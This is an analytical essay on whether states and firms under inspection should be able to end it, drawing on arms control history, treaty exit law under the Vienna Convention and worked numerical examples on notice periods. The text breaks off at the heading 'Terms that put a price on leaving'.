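# Whether states and firms under inspection should be able to end it

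## What a right to end inspections is, and who can hold it

An inspection is a check, usually on site, that somebody is keeping an agreement or obeying a law. Inspectors have counted missiles at Russian and American bases, measured uranium in enrichment plants and examined equipment at chemical factories. Unarmed observers patrol ceasefire lines. Auditors examine companies' accounts, and outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies.

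Most inspectors are there because the party they are checking, which may be a state, an armed group or a firm, agreed to let them in. Opinions differ on whether this monitored party should be able to withdraw that agreement. One view is that it should be free to end inspections whenever it asks. Another is that it should have no such power, since the party with the most to hide has the most reason to use it. A third view would let it end inspections only on conditions, such as giving long notice or stating a reason.

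The monitored party can be someone other than the host state, the state on whose territory the inspectors work. In a civil war, inspectors often monitor both the host government and a rebel army, but only the government can refuse them visas.

### What a party consents to

Consent begins with the regime as a whole: a state joins a treaty, or two armies sign a ceasefire that provides for monitors. In 1988 the United Nations Disarmament Commission agreed on sixteen principles of verification. One of them, which UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) reprints, describes an organisation as verifying "at the request and with the explicit consent of the parties". (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute, and the book is its handbook on inspections.)

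A state can accept part of a regime and decline the rest. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which are its accounting, cameras, seals and inspections for nuclear material. For years the agency mostly visited sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that these annual visits had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). IAEA members responded in 1997 with a model "Additional Protocol" that gives inspectors wider access, but they made it voluntary. By 2017, 148 countries had signed one. A country that had not signed could still be a treaty member in good standing.

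States normally consent to particular visits in advance, by joining a treaty. Some treaties set a quota of visits that each member must accept. Consent is more awkward for challenge inspections, which one state requests because it has evidence that another is cheating. According to UNIDIR, the accused state usually has no right to refuse, though a council of members may vote on whether the visit goes ahead.

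States can also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it designates for that state. The state may object at any time, even to someone it has already approved, and the agency must then propose somebody else. Some other treaties let a state reject every inspector of a given nationality. A government that rejects enough inspectors has ended inspections without announcing it. If repeated refusals would impede the IAEA's work, its Director General can therefore take the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

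An inspected party can often protect its secrets without refusing a visit, under rules known as managed access. A factory might cover a machine that has nothing to do with the treaty, or switch off certain computers while the inspectors walk through. Hiding evidence that the inspectors are entitled to see is still a violation. Managed access removes one of the honest reasons for wanting to end a visit.

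### Ending a visit, ending inspections and leaving the treaty

"Ending inspections" can mean acts of very different seriousness. A guard who turns a team away at the gate ends one visit, but the duty to admit the next team remains. A government can also stop all inspections while staying in the treaty and saying it still respects the treaty's limits. Or it can leave the treaty, which frees it from the limits as well as the inspections.

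How far a state can end inspections without leaving the treaty depends on the drafting. The standard safeguards agreement between the IAEA and an NPT member stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so the state cannot lawfully end inspections and stay in the treaty. By contrast, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty) set a time limit on some of the monitoring, which could then stop while the ban continued. Tying inspections to the treaty makes them harder to end, but it also means that a dispute about inspectors can end the ban itself.

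A right to exit can also be partial. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for submarine reactors. The state has to tell the agency, agree with it on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and keep it informed of how much material is involved. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

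### Who can hold the right to stop

In the simplest case, a single monitored party holds the right. Under this arrangement, called unilateral termination, the party can end the inspections by its own decision, usually by withdrawing from the treaty that provides for them. The United States withdrew in this way in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, although each side had checked compliance largely by satellite rather than by inspections.

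Under joint termination, inspections end early only if all the parties ask for it, so one government has no legal power to end them alone. Egypt and Israel arranged this for the observers in the Sinai.

A council of states may hold the right instead. The UN Security Council created two successive inspection bodies for Iraq, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, and Iraq had no power to dissolve either.

Inspectors can also hold the right to end inspections, within limits. Safeguards on a batch of nuclear material end when the IAEA, not the material's owner, determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become practically irrecoverable.

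Finally, in some cases nobody holds the right. The UN Charter has no exit clause. Other treaties suspend the right temporarily. Under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is at war when its notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the war is over.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared the exit terms of treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, looking for precedents for an agreement on AI. None of the treaties had a test for when it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

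### Notice, suspension and renewal

A notice period is the time between announcing an exit and the day the obligations end. It was six months under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, and three months under its successor, New START. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, required two years' notice, and notice from one party ended the treaty for all of them.

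Three months' notice is short for an international agreement. Finke cites an analysis of 86 such agreements by Koremenos and Nau in which a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten require at least that long. A state can leave the NPT with three months' notice but must give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement on climate. Whether three months is enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long a party needs, once it stops complying, to gain the advantage the agreement was meant to deny it.

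Many security treaties also require a departing state to give a reason. Under START and the ABM Treaty, the state had to cite "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state itself judged whether such events had occurred, so the requirement was more a duty to explain withdrawal than a barrier to it.

Suspension means that a party stops performing an agreement that remains formally in force. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, alleging American non-compliance, but it did not withdraw. A suspension is lawful only if it is based on the treaty's own terms, the consent of all the parties, or one of the grounds described below. While it lasts, the parties do not have to perform the agreement, but they must refrain from acts that would obstruct its resumption.

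Under a renewal clause, an inspection mandate lapses on a set date unless the parties extend it. Any party can therefore end inspections without giving notice or a reason, by declining to extend the mandate. New START, for example, had a ten-year term, which the parties extended once by five years, and it has now expired.

### The rules when the treaty is silent

Where an agreement leaves these things out, lawyers turn to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of treaties, describes the Convention as codifying established and binding customary law. Its rules therefore matter even to governments that never joined, such as the United States, which signed in 1970 but has not ratified.

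Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties can therefore always end a treaty together, even if its text doesn't mention this.

Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no exit clause is presumed unable to withdraw unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. Parties can avoid these limits by agreeing on easier exit terms when they negotiate the treaty.

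Article 60 deals with material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may terminate or suspend. With more parties it gets more complicated:

- All the others, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the offender alone or altogether.
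- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position.

Disarmament fits the last of these well, because one state's secret rearmament changes the calculation for all the others. Where inspection is essential to the treaty, shutting out inspectors could plausibly count as a material breach, but that breach would give only the other parties a way out of the treaty.

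Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

A state invoking breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If the dispute is still unresolved a year after an objection, either side can take it to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

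All of this applies only to written treaties between states. The Convention does not cover a ceasefire between a government and a rebel army, or a contract between a company and its evaluator.

### Why a firm's consent is different

States have courts and police to hold firms to their obligations, but usually no one has similar power over states. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces how Washington and Moscow handled accusations of cheating. Their treaties set up commissions where the two sides could talk, but no independent body to settle disputes or enforce compliance. Each side judged the other's compliance from its own analysis of the data. If talks failed, one or both could withdraw.

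The exception is the Security Council, which UNIDIR calls the only UN body able to make binding, enforceable decisions. It can require a state to disarm and send inspectors to verify that it has disarmed. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so in practice it has no authority over the United States, Russia or China.

A legislature can order a firm to admit inspectors and penalise it for refusing, so a firm inspected under a statute cannot end the inspection by withdrawing consent. A firm inspected under a contract or a public promise is in a position closer to a state's, at least until the government legislates. Sometimes a state consents on a firm's behalf. International inspectors visit private chemical plants, for example, because governments joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each of them to designate a national authority to see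 that the country meets its obligations.

States also have a reason not to end inspections that firms usually lack. Arms control is normally reciprocal, so a government that expels inspectors can expect to lose its own access to the other side. A company doesn't lose any access to its competitors when it dismisses an outside evaluator.

### What is left after an exit

The data already collected remain after inspections end, since nobody can make inspectors forget what they have seen. Seals, the tamper-evident markers that show whether anyone has moved equipment or entered a room, stay useful only if someone is allowed to return and read them. Ending a treaty releases the parties from future performance but does not affect the rights and obligations that its past operation created, so an earlier violation remains unlawful after the violator leaves.

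| Who can stop the inspections | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One party, by withdrawing | After the notice period, often three to six months in arms control | Data already collected; responsibility for earlier breaches; no continuing duty to keep seals intact unless the parties agreed one |
| One party, by suspending | At once in practice, whether or not lawful | The treaty itself; data; a duty not to obstruct a restart, which arguably protects seals |
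| One party, by declining to renew | On the expiry date | The same as after withdrawal |
| All parties jointly | Whenever they all agree | Data, and whatever else they choose to keep |
| A council | When it votes | Any other duties the council has imposed |
| The inspectors | When they make the required finding | Their records, and inspections of everything the finding does not cover |
| Nobody | No lawful exit without everyone's consent | All duties, including the duty to admit inspectors |

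## The case for letting the monitored party end inspections

A state that admits inspectors gives outsiders some control over what happens on its territory. Supporters of a right to end inspections think the state should be able to take that control back, just as it was free to refuse the inspectors at the start.

Some international lawyers regard leaving a treaty as an inherent right, which a state loses only if it has clearly agreed to give it up. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) traces this view to a 1927 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Other scholars think that some treaties, such as peace agreements, have to be permanent. The Vienna Convention is closer to this second view, because it presumes that a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause.

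A government that promises to admit inspectors for ten years is exercising its sovereignty, so sovereignty alone doesn't settle whether it should be able to end inspections early. But outside the Security Council's reach, no one can compel a government to make that promise, and a government that couldn't later withdraw might well refuse.

The right to end inspections can be useful even to a state that would rather continue them. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left two UN agencies, the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, to press them to change, and it later rejoined both. A state could put similar pressure on inspectors who were biased or kept exceeding their mandate, but also on inspectors who were merely thorough.

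### Joining because one can leave

In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book on treaty design, Koremenos argues that uncertainty about the future can make states pass up cooperation that would have benefited them. An exit clause is a kind of insurance against that uncertainty. Helfer expects such clauses to bring in more states, and perhaps to let them agree to more demanding terms. Finke thinks this will matter especially for AI, because governments are likely to change their minds about its risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields.

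An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the insurance can make. Suppose an agreement is worth +10 to a state if things go as expected, but there is a 20% chance that circumstances change. If they do, staying under inspection would be worth −60 to the state, while leaving would be worth −5.

- Without a right to leave, the agreement's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 8 − 12 = −4, so the state refuses to join.
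- With a right to leave, it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 8 − 1 = 7, so the state joins.

The other members also benefit, because four times out of five they get to inspect a state that would otherwise have stayed outside. With the right to end inspections, the state will join even if it puts the chance of trouble as high as two in three, whereas without that right it joins only if it puts the chance below one in seven.

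The example generously assumes that a state with no right to leave would stay and lose the full 60. It could break the treaty instead. If it then lost 30 through sanctions and reduced trust, the expected value of joining without an exit right would be 8 − 6 = 2, and the state would still join. With these numbers, the right to leave changes the decision only if the state would lose more than 40 by breaking the treaty.

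The main reply is that an easy exit also attracts states that already plan to leave. In the example, a state that is certain to leave loses only 5 by leaving. It will therefore join if it can first gain more than 5 from membership, perhaps through lifted sanctions or imported technology. If it could leave only by breaking the treaty and losing 30, the same plan would usually not be worthwhile.

Helfer accepts much of this. A strict exit clause, or none at all, helps to weed out states that are less serious about complying, while an easy one gives serious states less reason to invest in a treaty that their partners may soon quit. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), a working paper from the economics network CESifo, presents a model in which the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. This counts against the idea that exit rights allow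 deeper commitments, but the best agreement in the model always includes some chance that a state will leave.

Counting members does not settle the dispute, because the states that join a treaty when exit is made easier may be either cautious or opportunistic. States with poor compliance records sometimes join agreements as readily as states with good ones, or more readily, a puzzle that Meyer takes up in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010).

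The circumstances of each exit would be better evidence. If exit clauses mainly work as insurance, departures should follow events that nobody foresaw at signing and involve states that had complied until then. If they mainly attract opportunists, departures should come soon after the benefits arrive or just before inspectors reach a suspicious site, and investigators should find that the state had prepared to leave well before announcing it. Records of what governments intended when they signed would be better still, but governments tend to release them decades later, if at all.

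Researchers could also look for treaties whose exit terms changed while they were in force. After Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland walked out of UNESCO in the 1950s, the United States secured an amendment to UNESCO's constitution that allowed withdrawal, so researchers could in principle compare countries that joined before the amendment with those that joined after. But this is a single case, and UNESCO does not inspect weapons. Comparing treaties that have exit clauses with treaties that lack them is less reliable, because negotiators choose exit terms to suit the problem each treaty addresses.

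### What researchers have found about treaty exit

Lawyers used to think exit from treaties was very rare. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. Withdrawals generally increased over the period, but so did the number of states and treaties. He concluded that withdrawal was infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice.

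The count of withdrawals doesn't show whether states used the right to leave as insurance or opportunistically. Most departing states send a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons. Arms control treaties often require states to give reasons, but a government that had planned to leave all along would presumably give respectable ones.

Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the average agreement contains a withdrawal provision. Some treaties let a member leave at any time, while others bar exit for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. Helfer takes this variety as a sign that governments bargain over exit and don't just copy a standard clause.

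Research on notice periods supports a slower exit than many supporters of the right to end inspections might want. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied the 86 agreements that Finke uses to compare notice periods, 24 of which are environmental. They found that notice periods tend to be longer where there are enforcement problems, in which each member would gain by cheating while the others comply. Arms control usually has this problem, which is why it needs inspectors. Longer notice suits such agreements because each state wants to be able to leave, but also wants to know that its partners can't leave suddenly.

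Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested whether withdrawal clauses attract members, using data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. States also favoured types of withdrawal clause that they had accepted before. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the same officials advise on one treaty after another and come to prefer what they know.

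This is some support for the claim that the right to leave helps recruitment, but it concerns a right that takes effect slowly. It doesn't show that many states would join a treaty that let every member expel inspectors immediately. The stakes are also lower in a fisheries agreement, where a member's departure doesn't usually make the others fear an attack.

### Inspections that reveal too much

An honest state can have good reason to fear inspectors. A team that visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

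In a mathematical model of this argument, two states bargain over many rounds. One state might arm, and the other might respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. In each round, the first state chooses whether to allow monitoring. Monitoring makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the other state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

A deal with inspections therefore needs a level of openness between two limits. Below the lower limit, the inspected state would gain by arming in secret. Above the upper limit, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, no level of openness works and the states make no deal. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether the state was complying, some deal would always be possible,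 however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could add more inspectors.

Historical cases suggest that it is reasonable to fear inspections will expose sensitive information. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq after the Gulf War, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, when much of it was meant to keep Saddam alive and in power. AI companies have a similar worry about exposing trade secrets to outside evaluators.

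A right to end inspections is less clearly the answer. It would help a state that discovered spies among its inspectors, or whose relations with the inspecting side suddenly worsened. In the model, closing to monitoring helps in this way by stopping the other side from striking while the state is exposed. But a state can also shut inspectors out in order to arm. Doing so reveals its intentions, and it can expect an immediate response, but the gamble may still be worthwhile if it can arm quickly. For a deal to last, it has to offer the state at least as much as this gamble would. Making it easier to shut inspectors out would therefore rule out some deals, at least if it became easier for states with bad intentions too.

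Ending inspections also can't undo exposure, since the inspectors keep what they have already learned. It is often better to limit what they see. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. In the second round, they asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. By then Soviet leaders had also come to think that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it, and the two sides made a deal.

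Secrecy is a stronger argument for a right to end inspections when the evidence and the secrets are in the same place, because negotiators can't narrow the inspections to protect the secrets. For example, Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them.

### Inspectors who are no longer welcome

Inspectors, who are usually unarmed, depend on the people they monitor for visas, safe roads and protection. If a government or militia wants them gone and has no lawful way to send them home, it may harass them or stop protecting them. If it had the right to end the mission, the inspectors could leave in an orderly way. This is a serious concern for monitors on a ceasefire line, but much less so for auditors in an office.

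However, safety requires only that somebody can get the inspectors out quickly, and the organisation that sent them can hold that power. It has less reason than the monitored party to invent a danger. It will sometimes misjudge the risk or react too slowly, but the monitored party can still warn it that an area has become unsafe.

A more practical argument is that monitors can't do their job if the host is determined to stop them. Soldiers can block a road, and officials can take months over a visa, so a mission can remain in a country and see almost nothing. On this view, the right to end inspections only formalises a power the host already has. Egypt used that power in 1967 when it asked UN troops to leave.

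Helfer's history shows that states under enough pressure will leave even when the law bars them from doing so. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965, although the Charter has no exit clause, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier quit the World Health Organization. He also points out that a state can often cheat in secret instead of leaving. A state that withdraws lawfully has to tell its partners, so they at least know it is leaving.

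Indonesia and the Soviet bloc countries returned within a few years, which complicates the argument. They went along with the organisations' claim that they had only paused their participation, and returning states often paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. Helfer thinks this pattern suggests that closing the exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation. But the lack of an exit right may also have made it easier to come back, since the states had never formally left.

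The argument also applies only to governments that would expel inspectors whatever the consequences, since a legal right to end inspections makes little difference to them. Many governments that resent inspectors are undecided about expelling them, and the consequences matter to their decision. A state that leaves lawfully avoids the penalties that a treaty sets for violations, and its partners cannot treat its departure as a breach that frees them to respond in kind. A legal right to end inspections could therefore lead an undecided government to expel inspectors.

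## The case against a unilateral right to end inspections

Opponents of a unilateral right to end inspections argue mainly that it would do the most harm in the cases inspections are meant to catch. A government with a secret weapons programme has the strongest reason to send inspectors home when they are close to finding it.

Opponents also think the right does damage even when nobody uses it. A government that may end inspections at any time can threaten to do so whenever it dislikes where the inspectors want to go, whom they employ or what they plan to report.

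### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made a famous early version of the argument in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech he gave that June. He presented his government's proposal for an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would inspect and license the rest. Once this system was working, with punishments for breaking its rules, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

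Baruch wanted penalties for wilfully interfering with the authority, as well as for possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. But the Security Council's permanent members could veto any punishment, including punishment of themselves. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch said. He thought there would be too little time for a long debate after a violation. He believed another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized a plant that made nuclear material for peaceful purposes, and less if it had prepared in secret.

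Baruch's argument against a veto over punishment applies at least as well to a right to end inspections, though his speech did not mention withdrawal. A state usually vetoes its own punishment after the evidence has come out, so other governments know what it did and can respond outside the Council. Ending inspections can stop the evidence from coming out at all. Only five states have a veto, but every member of an agreement could have a right to end inspections.

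A Mexican amendment, published in the commission's papers (United Nations, 1946), came closer to dealing with this. It would have barred governments from obstructing inspection by veto "or otherwise", which would presumably have covered sending the inspectors home. The drafters listed the amendment among a few exceptions to the text they submitted to the full commission.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, opposed Baruch on the veto but agreed with him on much else. In a speech printed in the UN's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14* (1947), he called the need to punish violators "undoubtedly correct". He also accepted that the inspection body could make some of its decisions by majority vote, so he wasn't asking for a veto over everything inspectors did.

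He objected that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, where the Charter required the permanent members to be unanimous. He argued that abandoning that rule would undermine the UN and would assume from the start that the great powers were likely to cheat. He also thought the plan favoured the United States, which would keep its monopoly and go on making bombs while everyone else negotiated a detailed system of control. The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons first and had submitted a draft convention in June 1946.

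Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspections and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from that July.

The complaint about suspicion is weak, since any inspection assumes that somebody might cheat. The point about the Charter is more serious, because a majority that voted to punish the Soviet Union or the United States would have had to be ready to fight that country, whatever the voting rules. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, an account of the day Baruch spoke, describes delegates privately criticising the veto clause as "unrealistic".

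On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the ban on the veto (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan failed without Soviet support, and OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is a poor test of whether strict terms keep states out, though supporters of exit rights could cite it. The Soviet Union was already rushing to build its own bomb. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, so they might also have refused a plan with a generous exit clause.

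### How much a few weeks of access are worth

Inspectors usually have to find a lead, such as a delivery record that doesn't match the stock in a warehouse, and then spend time following it up before they can prove a violation. An example with invented numbers shows why that time matters.

Suppose a state is hiding a violation. Each month, inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a lead, independently of earlier months, and they need another 30 days of access to confirm it. The chance that they find at least one lead in a year is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%.

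- If the state can end access on the same day, it does so as soon as the inspectors find a lead. They never confirm anything.
- If access continues through a 60-day notice period, the state can still announce its exit as soon as they find a lead, but they confirm it with 30 days to spare. The chance that a year of inspections turns up a lead that they can confirm is the full 93%.

The inspectors are equally skilled and the state is equally guilty in both cases. The exit rule explains the whole difference in outcome, but only under certain assumptions.

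One assumption is that the state notices each lead at once. If it instead notices only half of them before the inspectors have finished, the inspectors have a 47% chance of success even with a right to same-day exit, because half the time they confirm their first lead before the state reacts. Discretion can therefore partly replace a notice period. But it is hard to stay discreet while asking for a particular set of records or a second visit to the same building.

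A state that can't tell when inspectors have found something may also leave before they find anything. A notice period then helps much less. If the state gives 60 days' notice when the inspectors have no leads, they must find one in the first 30 days to have time to confirm it, and their chance of doing so is 20%. That chance rises to 36% with three months' notice, as under New START, to 67% with the six months that START required, and to 91% with a year. A short notice period mainly helps inspectors catch states that wait too long to leave.

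The example also assumes that the state can't destroy the evidence. If it can empty a building in a week, 60 days of access, or even permanent access, won't help inspectors who need 30 days to get inside. They would have to secure the site immediately, with seals, cameras or people who stay there overnight. How much this matters depends on the violation, since deleting computer files is much easier than removing a reactor. Continued access has some value even when a state can remove the evidence, because the state may have to dismantle part of its secret programme to do so.

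Confirming a lead matters because other governments are often reluctant to act. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines the dispute over a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty. Nobody now disputes the violation, but at the time America's allies doubted that it was serious. Governments that hesitate over a radar will probably hesitate more over an unexplained delivery record, especially if confronting the state would be expensive.

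Ending inspections can also be risky when there is no violation to find yet. Under the INF Treaty, inspections continued for ten years after the three-year period for destroying the missiles. Koch and her colleagues say that this seemed long enough when the two sides agreed to it. The United States announced a Russian violation years after the inspections had ended. The treaty set that end date, but a government that sent inspectors home while relations were good would leave the same gap in inspections, which a later government could exploit.

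### What a threat to leave can buy

Suppose an inspection team wants to visit a military site that the host government considers off limits. The team would learn something about one site if the government agreed, but would lose access to every other site as well if the government responded by ending inspections, so the team may well decide not to ask.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team values its continuing access at 100 and the visit at 20. If there is a one-in-six chance that the request will make the government leave, the expected gain (5/6 × 20) and the expected loss (1/6 × 100) are both about 16.7. If the risk is higher, the team does better by staying away. The government can therefore protect the site without leaving, by convincing the inspectors that the risk is higher than one in six.

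A government could also use the threat of ending inspections to influence other decisions. It might object to a persistent inspector and hint that the mission's future depends on replacing her. It might ask inspectors to describe a discrepancy as "unresolved" when they would have called it a violation. Each concession can look reasonable, because an imperfect inspection is usually better than none. But after several, the mission may be checking only what the government is willing to show, while other states are still reassured by its reports.

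If this happens often, counting the missions that governments have ended will understate the effect of the right to end them. The evidence would be in internal records of visits that inspectors planned and then dropped, or of findings that became milder before publication. Inspection bodies have good reasons to keep such records confidential, so the argument is hard to test. It rests more on reasoning about incentives than on documented cases.

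The threat to leave is also limited by what the government would lose, such as access to the other side's bases or relief from sanctions. Inspectors who know this can insist on seeing a site despite the threat. The threat is weaker still if inspectors keep their access during the notice period, because they can visit the site before it ends.

Without a right to end inspections, a government could still threaten to break the agreement, hold up visas or close roads. But these acts would be unlawful, so the government would find it harder to present the dispute to its partners as a routine disagreement about procedure.

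### Whether a ban on leaving can keep inspectors in place

The strongest objection is that a written ban on ending inspections does not stop a state from ending them. The United Nations Charter has no exit clause, yet Indonesia still left. A state that is secretly building weapons has already broken its agreement and may be willing to break another clause. The same objection applies to notice periods. In the timing example, the inspectors succeed only because a state that has been cheating all year keeps its promise to admit them for another 60 days.

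The historical record gives the reply some support. Koch and colleagues examined four cases: Germany's evasion of the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Legal obligations did not prevent the violations in any of these cases, though fear of detection had some effect in Germany and Iraq. Only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and successfully, after the United States had pressed its demand for more than six years and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

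In most of these cases the violator cared more about cheating than the other governments cared about stopping it. By 1927, for example, Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Versailles terms, while Germany wanted to restore its national greatness. Because the researchers chose cases in which a state had broken the rules, their study can't show how often rules work. They acknowledge this, but add that arms control agreements nobody ever violated are rare.

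Opponents of exit rights can answer that a ban needs other measures to support it. Baruch asked for "an international law with teeth in it", and he thought a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb would convince no one. His plan would also have made it physically harder to shut the authority out. A guard can turn away a visiting inspector, but the authority's own staff would have run the dangerous plants, so a government would have had to seize a plant to remove them. Since no one else could lawfully run such a plant, other countries that saw a government operating one would have known it was breaking the rules.

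Koch and colleagues suggest another way to enforce inspections after a war, by sending armed escorts with permission to use force. This might work in a defeated or much weaker country, but it would not work in the United States, Russia or China, where forcing a way into a weapons site could start a nuclear war.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a ban on withdrawing from inspections changes what governments do when nobody is prepared to use force. Only the record of actual inspections can settle this. If a ban helps, governments bound by one will tend to keep admitting inspectors during disputes that lead other governments to expel them, and those that shut inspectors out anyway will tend to face worse consequences than governments that were free to do so. If a ban makes no difference, access will tend to depend on the host's interests and strength, whatever the agreement says.

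The comparison could mislead, because Iraq had just lost a war in 1991 and had little choice about accepting a ban on leaving, while other governments accept one because they don't expect to want to leave. Inspections might therefore break down early in a country like Iraq even if the ban helped, and last for years among willing members even if the ban had no effect.

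## The case for a right to leave with conditions

Supporters of a conditional right accept that governments sometimes have honest reasons to end inspections, and that a government about to be caught will claim to have one. They look for conditions on leaving that an honest government could accept but that would spoil a dishonest one's plans, rather than trying to tell the two apart in advance.

### Terms that share or slow the decision

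Under joint termination, which Egypt and Israel chose for the Sinai, a government that wants to expel inspectors for finding something needs the consent of the other side, which will want them to stay. But a party that benefits from the inspections, or just wants something to trade, can keep them going after they have stopped being useful and demand concessions in return for its consent. The rule also gives no protection when all the parties want the inspectors gone, as two governments might if both were cheating.

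A notice period gives the other parties time to react, but only if inspectors keep full access until the last day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs 60 days to gain a decisive advantage once inspectors stop watching, and that its partners need 150 days to prepare a response. The notice period must then be at least 90 days. If the state must admit inspectors throughout that period, it can't start unseen until they leave, and its partners are ready in time. If it can bar inspectors on the day it gives notice, it can gain the advantage by day 60, which is 90 days before its partners are ready, however long the notice period is.

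A three-month wait before leaving is hardest on a state with a real emergency. A government that has found a spy on the inspection team would have to keep showing inspectors its bases for those three months. Drafters could soften this by letting the government reject that inspector at once, or cover more of its equipment from view, while the inspections continue.

A treaty can also let a third body, such as a court or a council of member states, decide whether inspections end, so that the monitored party doesn't judge its own case. But council members may vote for their allies, and a state that loses the vote has to keep inspectors it distrusts.

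Even when only a council can end inspections, it does not control access to the site. In November 2016 the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, ordered inspections twice a year at Syria's Barzah research centre. Only the council could end them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the first visit. The OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice in January 2017. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds and let the team in more than five weeks after the original announcement. The inspectors then left some areas unvisited, although the council had required access to every room.

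Greengarden suspects that Syria used the delay to move evidence but can't show that it did. Either way, a ban on ending inspections is worth much less if the monitored party can keep postponing them.

### Terms that put a price on leaving

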